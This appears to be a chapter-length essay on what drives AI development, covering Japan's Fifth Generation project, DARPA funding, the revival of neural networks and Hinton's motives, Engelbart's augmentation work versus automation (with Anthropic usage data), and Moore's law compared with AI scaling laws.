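Japan revived funding for AI research. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason with stored knowledge and talk with their users. Eight Japanese firms lent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo, which based its plans on logic programming, the subject that had survived in Edinburgh. The ministry spent about $400 million.

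In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan could come to dominate computing. Britain responded to Japanese competition with the Alvey programme, which had £350 million over five years from government and industry for several kinds of computing, including AI under the new name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Britain had cut off AI funding out of scepticism about the field and restored it out of fear of a foreign competitor, although nobody had refuted Lighthill.

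The American response was Strategic Computing, a program on which DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a system to help manage battles. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) has chapters titled "Robert Kahn: Visionary" and "Robert Cooper: Salesman". Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to advance machine intelligence in general. Cooper, the agency's director, had to get the money from Congress and did so by pointing to the military machines and the Japanese threat.

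The vehicle followed roads by itself, but slowly, and the army wanted something that could cross rough country. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut spending on AI, which he thought had produced clever programs for particular problems but no general method. The market for the specialised computers companies had bought to run AI software collapsed the same year. DARPA wound down the vehicle programme by the end of the decade. Japan's project finished in 1992 with working machines that few people wanted, because ordinary computers had caught up, and the ministry gave the software away.

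This race ended without a treaty. DARPA made its cuts about five years before the Japanese project closed, so the United States did not relax because its rival had dropped out. American officials still feared Japan, and in 1991 Congress passed a law to promote faster computers and networks, but the officials had stopped believing that AI was the way to win. This fits the formal race model described earlier, in which rivals can ease off when the prize looks smaller or less certain. It also suggests a limit to the rivalry explanation, because fear of competitors does not determine which technology a government pursues. Somebody has to persuade the government to choose one, and in the early 1980s AI researchers did much of the persuading.

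Much of the work continued under other names. Speech recognition improved steadily with DARPA funding, and the agency's planning software helped schedule American transport in the 1991 Gulf War. At Carnegie Mellon, which was building self-driving vehicles, Dean Pomerleau trained a program in 1989 to steer by watching a human driver. It was a neural network, a type of program that most of the field had given up on twenty years earlier.

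### Neural networks in the lean years

A neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, joined by connections of different strengths. A training program shows it examples and adjusts the connections until its answers improve, so nobody has to write rules for it. "Neuron nets" were on the Dartmouth agenda, and the US Navy paid for an early version, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn some easy distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on. Networks with more layers could represent these distinctions, but nobody had a good way to train them, and American funders mostly backed programs that worked with rules and symbols.

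Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, just as Lighthill was finishing his report. His supervisor had lost faith in the approach and urged him to change subject. Hinton had trouble finding funding in Britain afterwards and left for the United States. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the network's answer to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, then adjusts the connections to reduce it.

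In 1987 Hinton moved to Toronto, partly because he did not want to depend on the Pentagon. This meant giving up a major source of funding for AI research, which is good evidence that he wasn't simply following the money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported him, and from 2004 it paid for a small programme that kept him in touch with other researchers who believed in neural networks.

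One of them, Yann LeCun, was funded instead by AT&T. At its Bell Laboratories he built a network that read handwriting, and by the late 1990s machines that used it were reading at least a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. AT&T nevertheless broke itself up in 1996, which split up his research group. Neural networks had made a useful product years before the boom, but industry still did not invest much more in them. By the early 2000s other methods worked just as well on the small data sets then available, and LeCun and his colleagues had trouble getting papers on neural networks accepted.

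In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in a competition to identify objects in photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test pictures, against 26.2% for the next best entry. They trained the network with backpropagation, a method that a *Nature* paper had popularised 26 years earlier and that was itself older. The improvement came mostly from faster chips, which gamers had paid for, and from a larger collection of labelled pictures than anyone had assembled before, though better technique also helped. The Dartmouth proposal had been wrong to treat machine capacity as less of an obstacle than programming.

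Hinton and his two students formed a company with no products and auctioned it that December. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese firm Baidu and the young London company DeepMind all bid. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and sold to Google because he preferred to work there. His motives for the sale included money as well as curiosity. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he said he had needed several million dollars to be sure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would always be provided for, and that he could not earn that much as an academic.

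### "Technically sweet"

People who think curiosity drives dangerous research often quote the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where Rotblat worked. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he told a government hearing in 1954, adding that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. The hearing was about whether he could keep his security clearance, and he had been asked why he changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had led a committee that advised against a crash programme to build one, but he stopped resisting after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design in 1951 that looked certain to work.

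Oppenheimer explained that the 1949 plan made little technical sense, so people could also argue that they did not want the bomb even if they could have it. Once the design was good, only the military, political and humane questions remained. He was defending his loyalty at the time and had reason to make his opposition sound technical. If he was being frank, curiosity weakens objections as well as prompting research, since a scientist who opposes a machine partly because it won't work may have few objections left once it does.

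Hinton made a similar remark at a 2015 Royal Society meeting in London, which Raffi Khatchadourian described in *The Doomsday Invention* in the *New Yorker*. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not expect machines to match human intelligence before 2070, so he thought the harm was at least half a century away.

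By May 2023 Hinton thought it could be much closer, and he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told Metz of the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. Metz reported that Hinton no longer paraphrased Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on dangerous technology. This excuse resembles Merton's view that discoveries become virtually inevitable once enough people pursue them. That view is probably true of neural networks by 2012, when several groups were working on them, and less obviously true of the 1980s. After sharing the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, Hinton said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but worried about the overall result.

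Researchers were putting off the argument about consequences long before Hinton. In June 1972, a month before Lighthill dated his report, McCarthy, Michie and eight others met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found a record of the dangers they listed, which included loss of control over systems too complex to understand, tools for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition. McCarthy said it was too early to speculate, and the group committed itself to nothing. Powell thinks McCarthy's claim was disingenuous and partly a response to threats to the researchers' funding. Insecure funding did not make them more cautious, at least in public, because admitting to dangers might have lost them what support they had.

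### What researchers will give up

Economists have tried to measure how much scientists value doing science. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had job offers from companies and universities. He compared different offers to the same person, because the most able scientists get both higher salaries and more freedom, which would distort comparisons between people. Jobs that let the scientist publish paid roughly a quarter less, and jobs that let them follow the wider research in the field also paid less.

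Curiosity is only part of the reason for that discount, because publications build a reputation that can bring a better salary later. Scientists also differ in how much they value publishing. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want for a job that did not allow publishing. Most preferred to publish, but a sizeable share would not give up any salary for it.

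AI researchers were offered much larger sums in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg began hiring a team at Meta to build superintelligence. Sam Altman claimed that June that Meta had offered his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million. As a competitor, he had an interest in embarrassing Meta, and one researcher who left for Meta called the figure false. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, who was 24, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted when Meta doubled the offer. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Andrew Tulloch refused a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta disputed. He stayed at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up he had co-founded, until October, when he moved to Meta.

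These cases are weak evidence about motives. A very large offer does not show that its recipient works for money, because its size depends on how much rival firms will bid. Someone who would do the research for a professor's salary can still accept $100 million for it. A refusal is also weak evidence of idealism if the person owns part of a start-up that investors value in the billions. Deitke's case does show that the amount mattered to him. Some researchers may have turned down Meta because they preferred another company's mission or approach to safety, as Anthropic's leaders said of their staff, but those staff also held shares that were rising fast in value.

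Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the people he was recruiting wanted as few staff as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. A curious researcher would ask for both, but so would an ambitious one. Universities can no longer supply that many chips. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

Curiosity therefore explains well why people began AI research and why a few kept working on neural networks after the field had moved on, but it does not explain the present scale well. In 2012 three people with two gaming cards could lead the world. A frontier model now needs data centres that only very rich firms or states can pay for, and they have their own reasons for paying. If the money disappeared, the largest training runs would stop, but many researchers would carry on with smaller models, and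 the work would grow again quickly if funding returned. Japan built its national programme on ideas that had survived the British cuts, and four companies were bidding for Hinton's ideas within months of his students' result.

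## Engelbart's laboratory: machines to extend the mind

In the 1960s ARPA paid John McCarthy to build thinking machines. It also paid Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer a few miles away in Menlo Park, California, to build machines that would help people think. Engelbart's aim reflects the wish to extend human powers, which is much older than computers.

### Hammers, hooks and threshing machines

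The German philosopher Ernst Kapp set out the first full theory of this idea, which he called organ projection, in *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877). He thought toolmakers unknowingly copy their own organs, so that a hammer repeats the forearm and fist, a hook the bent finger and a bowl the cupped hand. He compared railways with blood vessels and the telegraph with nerves. He also thought people learned about their bodies from their tools, as when the camera obscura helped them understand the eye.

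Critics reply that many machines, such as the wheel, resemble no organ. The sewing machine succeeded only after inventors stopped imitating a seamstress's hand and used two threads and a needle with its eye near the point. A defender of Kapp can give up the resemblance and say that a tool extends people if it lets them do more. This covers the wheel, but not everyone affected by a machine gains from it. The threshing machines that rioters broke in 1830 helped farmers at their labourers' expense. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that the craftsman uses his tool, whereas in the factory the machine uses the worker. Anyone who explains a machine by the wish for greater powers therefore has to say whose powers it increases.

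### Licklider's fig tree

J.C.R. Licklider thought about this problem before he had ARPA's money to spend. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he proposed a partnership between people and computers like that of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and computers would do the routine work. He contrasted this with the "mechanically extended man", whose tools only extended his arm or eye. Automation had already moved beyond that, he wrote, and in some systems people stayed on mainly to do what engineers had not managed to automate.

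J. C. R. Licklider's evidence was slight, since he studied only himself, but telling. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had plotted the graphs, he could compare them in seconds.

Licklider, one of the founders of the extension tradition, saw the partnership between people and computers as a stage on the way to machines that would do most thinking alone. He cited an Air Force estimate that by 1980 machines could solve militarily important problems by themselves. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

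### A pencil tied to a brick

In about 1950, Engelbart concluded that the world's problems were becoming complex faster than people were learning to deal with them, and he decided to spend his career improving people's ability to do so. The Air Force paid for *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the report in which he worked out how.

Engelbart argued that nobody thinks with the brain alone, so the unit to improve is a person together with language, artefacts, methodology and training. A change in one part alters what the others can do. For example, few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it with numerals (language), pencil and paper (artefacts), a procedure for carrying digits (methodology) and some years of school (training). If any one of these is missing, the ability mostly disappears.

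To show how much tools matter, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slow, large and clumsy. He asked what a civilisation would be like if it had no better way to write. People would write fewer notes and drafts, and schools would teach differently, so the tool would affect which kinds of thinking were worth attempting. He then imagined the opposite, a machine that let a writer assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones. Writers would try out more arrangements of their ideas because doing so would take less effort. The machine he described was much like a word processor, though most people who used computers at the time never operated one directly.

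Engelbart proposed to start with the researchers, who would use each improved tool to build the next, a loop he called bootstrapping. AI companies now describe a similar loop, in which they use their models to build better ones, except that the models do more of the researchers' work each time.

### The demonstration and the end of the laboratory

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated his Stanford Research Institute group's computer system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. For ninety minutes he edited text on a screen, jumped between linked documents and pointed with a mouse, which his colleague Bill English had built. He also worked on a shared document with a colleague in Menlo Park, about thirty miles away, whose face appeared on the same screen. The audience gave him a standing ovation. ARPA, the space agency NASA and the Air Force had paid for the work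 as research and were not buying a product.

The laboratory declined within a few years. Xerox opened a research centre in nearby Palo Alto in 1970 and hired several of Engelbart's people, including English. Robert Taylor, who had funded Engelbart from both NASA and ARPA, went there too. ARPA cut its support during the 1970s, and in 1977 the institute sold the system to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Engelbart also disagreed with many of his staff about training. He expected users to spend months learning his system, which included a five-key pad for typing with one hand, and they wanted a computer that a beginner could use.

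Xerox built that kind of machine in 1973, and Apple sold one to the public as the Macintosh in 1984. Engelbart recalled that his institute had licensed the mouse to Apple for something like $40,000. Later computers kept the mouse and linked documents but dropped the five-key pad and the long training. The wish to extend human abilities started this work, and public money paid for it. Companies hoping to sell office equipment then continued it in a form that suited their customers. The extension account predicts this sort of redirection, but the economic account is needed to explain the direction it took.

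### AI that does the whole job

Engelbart's system did nothing until somebody used it. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system still extends somebody's powers, since a founder who directs a thousand software agents can do what once took a large company. But it replaces the people the founder would otherwise have hired, as the threshing machine replaced farm labourers.

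The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that this outcome is likely but avoidable. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. His argument begins with workers' bargaining power. Workers remain indispensable when a machine helps them, so they can ask for a share of the gains, but if the machine imitates them well enough to replace them, the gains go to its owner.

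He then claims that imitation also creates less value. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their jobs, from herding sheep to making pots, they would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pottery but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then comes from goods that didn't exist at the time. Similarly, a bookshop that replaced its cashiers with robots would save a little money, but Amazon gained far more by changing how people find and buy books.

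If helping people is worth more, somebody has to explain why the effort goes elsewhere. Brynjolfsson gives a reason for each of three groups:

- Researchers like to copy human abilities because a person who can do the task proves that it is possible. A professor can hand it to a student as a project with a clear finish.
- Managers find it easy to swap a machine into one task and measure the result, and wages are the largest cost in most firms. Investors also like businesses that can grow without hiring.
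- Policymakers tax wages more heavily than machines, and they leave training to firms, which spend too little on it because a trained worker can leave for a competitor.

People who lose their economic importance also lose political influence, so they are trapped, unable to insist later on a share of the wealth. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, whose supporters promised to compensate the losers and mostly did not. He proposes removing the incentives that favour imitation, and says that slowing technology is not the answer.

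### The reply from cost

The strongest objection to machines that extend workers' abilities is that machines that replace workers may be cheaper. If an insurance clerk costs $30 an hour and settles 10 claims in that time, each claim costs $3. An assistant program that costs $3 an hour might let her settle 30, which would lower the cost to $1.10. If another program can settle claims by itself for 40 cents each, the insurer will replace her unless that program's extra mistakes cost more than 70 cents a claim. To match its price, she would have to settle more than 80 claims an hour, and the insurer would then need only about an eighth as many clerks as it did without the assistant program. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, conclude from similar reasoning that full automation is inevitable.

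The sum also shows a weakness in Brynjolfsson's distinction. A tool that helps one worker can replace another, and it protects jobs only if people buy much more of the product when it gets cheaper. That happened in his own example, the jet engine, which let each pilot carry far more passengers but still increased the number of pilots because many more people flew. Cheaper claims processing doesn't raise demand in the same way, because the number of claims depends on events such as house fires.

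Evidence on whether a person adds anything is mixed. Brynjolfsson reported that he and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That work dates from 2018, and AI has since taken on many tasks that looked safe from automation then. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that holds at work, the case for keeping a person involved weakens as the models improve, as Licklider expected. However, the experiments mostly gave people fixed tasks, which left little room for the new products on which Brynjolfsson's argument depends.

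### What people do with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index series has the most detailed figures on how people use AI. Claude sorts samples of anonymised conversations into five types, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only passes back corrections. In augmentation, the user learns something, works through a task with Claude step by step, or asks Claude to check their work.

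| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Handed over with minimal back-and-forth (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

These figures, from the January edition by Anthropic (2026), cover Claude's consumer website and app. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to stay involved in the autumn, but it still thought the underlying trend was towards automation. The next edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), found that augmentation had risen slightly again by February. People who had used Claude for six months or more were also more likely to work step by step with it, although the company had earlier guessed that experienced users would delegate more.

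Businesses that connect their own software to Claude use it differently, and in September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of that use as automation. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, because the later sample included much traffic from Claude Code, a programming tool that splits one job into many small requests. Customer service was a common automated use.

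Product design strongly affects how much people delegate. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each user left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat but one instruction in Claude Code. The difference was smaller, but still present, when the products used the same model.

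This evidence covers only one company's customers, and the company's own model classifies their conversations. The line between automation and augmentation is also thin, because a user who asks for an email and then for a more casual version counts as automating, while one who reworks it with Claude counts as augmenting. The larger problem is that classifying conversations doesn't show the effect on jobs, since someone who works closely with Claude all day may be doing what three colleagues used to do.

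For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), only two of the companies had eliminated a role and put someone out of work, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut contractors, often abroad, whose tasks were easy to specify and therefore to automate. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* adds that 80 of the 100 internal tools that interviewees described in detail automated work people had done by hand. Yet the companies mostly reported gains in output rather than savings, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles, as Brynjolfsson would expect. The sample was small and not random, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

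Both effects appear at Anthropic, where AI is extending what experienced engineers can do while people at the start of their careers have fewer ways to get hired. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that output per employee rose as people adopted AI agents, and that by August the agents employees were directing worked six hours for every hour of human work. Meanwhile, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

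The balance between automating work and assisting workers could matter a great deal for wages. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes three scenarios that economists prepared for Anthropic. In one, AI fully automates three-quarters of the work it does and assists with the rest, and wages fall from 60% of American income to 56.1% by 2030. In a more extreme one, AI fully automates 90% of its tasks and the share falls to 45.2%. These scenarios are not forecasts, and AI also does much more work in the more extreme one, so the higher share of automation explains only part of the difference.

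### "Personal superintelligence"

Companies know that people prefer help to replacement. In the survey Anthropic reported in June, more than half of about 9,700 Claude users hoped for an economy in which people work alongside AI, and slightly over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Microsoft named its assistant Copilot in 2023, and by 2025 it was telling managers they could add "digital labor" to their teams.

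Mark Zuckerberg made the most explicit promise in July 2025, when he wrote in a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta wanted to give everyone a superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole. Two months earlier, in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he had described how a business might soon give Meta an objective and a bank account and let Meta's AI produce the advertisements. That would extend what the owner of a small shop can do without an agency they could never afford, and it would replace the people who work at agencies. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so both plans suit it. The essay is better evidence of what the public wants to hear than of which kind of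 AI Meta will build.

### Can anyone steer it?

If the wish to extend human powers drives AI development, incentives can redirect the work but little will stop it, because people who gain one ability soon want another. There is fairly good evidence that incentives can redirect invention where somebody can tell the kinds of tool apart. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied car-industry patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, taxes included, invented more in electric and hybrid vehicles and less in petrol engines. They also tended to keep inventing in the field they already knew, which is a reason to start redirecting the work early.

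AI has no dividing line that clear, which also makes it hard to redirect through tax. Steering may work better where AI is used. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI, although a writer may choose to with the studio's consent. The contract settled who controls the use of AI in one well-organised trade, but it did not slow the companies that build it.

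The other half of the prediction, that little stops this kind of work, has been tested less well. Engelbart's laboratory lost its money and most of its people, and personal computers were built anyway, but nobody was trying to prevent them, and Xerox and Apple had their own reasons to build them. Today a company that wanted only to extend people's abilities could do a great deal with existing models. Much of the spending on larger ones pays for systems that can work longer without human help, which the wish to extend people's abilities does not explain.

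## Moore's law and scaling laws: does technology carry itself forward?

Companies may keep building larger models partly because they already have the data centres, engineers and contracts with chipmakers, and everyone involved expects the next model to be better, as the momentum account would suggest. Computer chips are a good test of this account because their makers improved them at a nearly constant rate for about fifty years.

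### Do machines make history?

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives us the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. He found two claims in it: technology develops in a fixed order, and each stage imposes a particular kind of society. He defended a cautious version of both, but the first is more relevant here. He thought no society could reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity.

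Heilbroner's evidence was that different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that inventions seldom leap far ahead of existing practice. For example, nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists could say in general terms what people would be able to build in twenty-five years. He admitted that this evidence fell short of proof. The founders of Mechanize rely on similar evidence in an essay claiming that the future of AI is "already written".

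He explained the order in which technologies appear by what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria invented a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. A useful engine needed large, accurate iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble making a piston fit. Many industries have to improve together before a new machine is practical, and that takes capital, which accumulates slowly.

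Even if technologies develop in a fixed order, their pace may vary. Manufacturers in France and then in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method failed in both countries for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner also thought that technology seems to advance on its own mainly in a particular period, when markets have spurred invention and public bodies have hardly begun to guide it. If he was right, the sense that nobody can stop AI comes partly from weak institutions.

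Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power, asked how a technology changes as it ages, and first set out the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article about the German chemical company BASF. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen with nitrogen at high pressure, and during the war it built a huge plant at Leuna to supply the army. After the war, BASF still had the plant, as well as chemists and engineers who were expert in high-pressure work and had too little to do. They turned to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel, and in December 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, secured a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

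This is how momentum is supposed to work. The army no longer needed explosives, but the plant and the skills remained, and the people who had them looked for another use. However, the work could not pay for itself, and a government had to decide to support it.

Hughes did not think momentum made technology unstoppable. American Heritage, introducing an interview with him, recalled his account of small-town councils in Victorian England that blocked electrification for years, and reported that such episodes had convinced him technology was "quite tamable". Mature systems are harder to change. In *American Genesis* (1989) he suggested that changing them might take a combination of chance events, catastrophe and conversion (many people changing their minds). He later gave the example of American carmakers, who moved to smaller cars in the 1970s only after combined pressure from an oil embargo,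 new regulations and foreign competition. On this account, a single law or a single bad year will seldom be enough to change a mature system.

### Moore's timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a short article in a trade magazine called *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. An integrated circuit, or chip, packs many electronic components onto one piece of silicon. Moore explained that the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip. Using fewer wastes silicon and packaging, while using more produces too many faulty chips that have to be thrown away. The lowest-cost number was then about 50 and had doubled roughly every year. Moore projected that it would keep doubling at that rate for ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975. That year he revised his forecast to a doubling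 every two years, which the industry roughly kept to for decades.

Moore's law describes what one industry did, and nothing in physics requires it. The industry had customers throughout. The American armed forces and space programme bought nearly all the early integrated circuits, and computer makers later became the main buyers.

The trend became a timetable because chipmakers depend on many other companies. A firm that develops a more precise machine for printing circuits can't sell it until other firms have developed suitable chemicals and measuring instruments. In the early 1990s the American industry's trade association began to publish a roadmap that listed what each kind of supplier had to achieve, and by when, for the doublings to continue. The roadmap became international at the end of the decade, and its last edition appeared in 2016. Red cells in its tables marked targets that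 nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory, so suppliers could see which research was most urgent. Heilbroner had said that industries must advance together, and the chip companies used the roadmap to coordinate this.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a steady technological trend is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which lasts partly because engineers and investors expect it to last and act accordingly. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer, for example, started from the expected rate of progress and worked backwards to the design. He told MacKenzie he had decided that the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. Better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used enough processors working together to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

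Moore said much the same of his own law in the 1990s. Once the roadmap existed, every company knew that it would fall behind if it left the curve, so rivalry as well as momentum helped sustain the law. Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who make the broader point that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences even if the belief is false.

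Expecting a trend to continue is not always enough to sustain it, though. Until the early 2000s chipmakers also raised the clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take each second. Intel expected to reach 10 gigahertz, but the chips became too hot. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor it had already announced, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since. Chipmakers shifted their effort to putting several processors on each chip, much as BASF's chemists had moved from ammonia to petrol.

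### Eighteen times the researchers

MacKenzie's argument explains why firms kept trying. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, calculates how much research their effort took. It divides chip-related research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. By the 2010s, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about 35% a year only because the industry hired more people, while each researcher's contribution fell by about 7% a year, or by half in a decade.

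A physical object with momentum keeps moving without a push, but chipmakers had to increase their effort every year to maintain the same rate of progress. This is consistent with Hughes's idea of momentum, because he was describing how people acquire reasons to keep paying. However, the trend would not have continued if the spending had stopped.

Some chipmakers stopped developing more advanced chips. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, one of the largest contract chipmakers, gave up its next generation of chips because of the expense, leaving only Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC at the leading edge. In 2012 those three had agreed to pay about €1.4 billion towards research at the Dutch firm ASML, mostly because they needed a new kind of printing machine that ASML could not easily finance alone. Chipmakers began using the machines for mass production around 2019, about a decade later than the industry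 had once hoped.

The economic and rivalry accounts therefore explain Moore's law at least as well as the momentum account does. Chipmakers invested because customers would pay for better chips and because falling behind was ruinous. Rising costs also left fewer companies whose decisions matter, so the trend should have become easier to interrupt, although nobody was trying to.

### What ten times the compute buys

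AI acquired its own trend line in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, Dario Amodei among them, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many language models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted the next piece of a text. The measure, called loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a better model has a lower loss. A scaling law is a regularity that links such an error to a model's size, its data and its compute. For compute the team found, approximately,

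loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Each further tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by another 11%.

| Compute, compared with the first model | Loss, compared with the first model | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100 times | 0.79 | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.50 | 50% |

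Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, but small cuts in loss can matter. If a model starts with a loss of 2, the typical probability it gives to the correct next piece of text is about 13.5%. Ten times the compute raises this to about 17%, and the gain applies to every piece of text the model reads or writes.

Scaling laws mattered to funders because the line was straight (on logarithmic axes) over many orders of magnitude. Robert Morison had called the Dartmouth grant a gamble, and ARPA could not know in 1971 what its speech programme would achieve. With a scaling law, a laboratory could train a few small models, draw the line through their results and calculate the loss of a far larger model before paying for it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) said the company had predicted that model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.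 A large training run came to resemble a construction project, with an estimated cost and a specified result. Investors could decide how much to spend without judging whether the research idea was good.

The specification had a large gap, because the scaling law predicts loss but not usefulness. Nobody could tell from the law at what loss a model could write a working program, or whether customers would pay for it.

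Moore's law predicts how long the next doubling will take, but the scaling law predicts only what a given increase in compute will achieve. How fast compute grows depends on the people who pay for the chips. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, reports that AI companies extrapolated the laws and invested heavily in chips, and that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022 as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half.

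MacKenzie's argument applies to that spending but not to the scaling law itself. If everyone lost faith in AI, ten times the compute would still cut the loss by the same amount, but nobody would buy it. Engineers can predict roughly how much progress a given amount of money will bring, but that doesn't make the spending inevitable.

### After the 2020 law

The 2020 formula is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that companies had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion adjustable connections, did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion and used about the same compute. The law kept the same general form, but the best way to divide compute between model size and training text changed.

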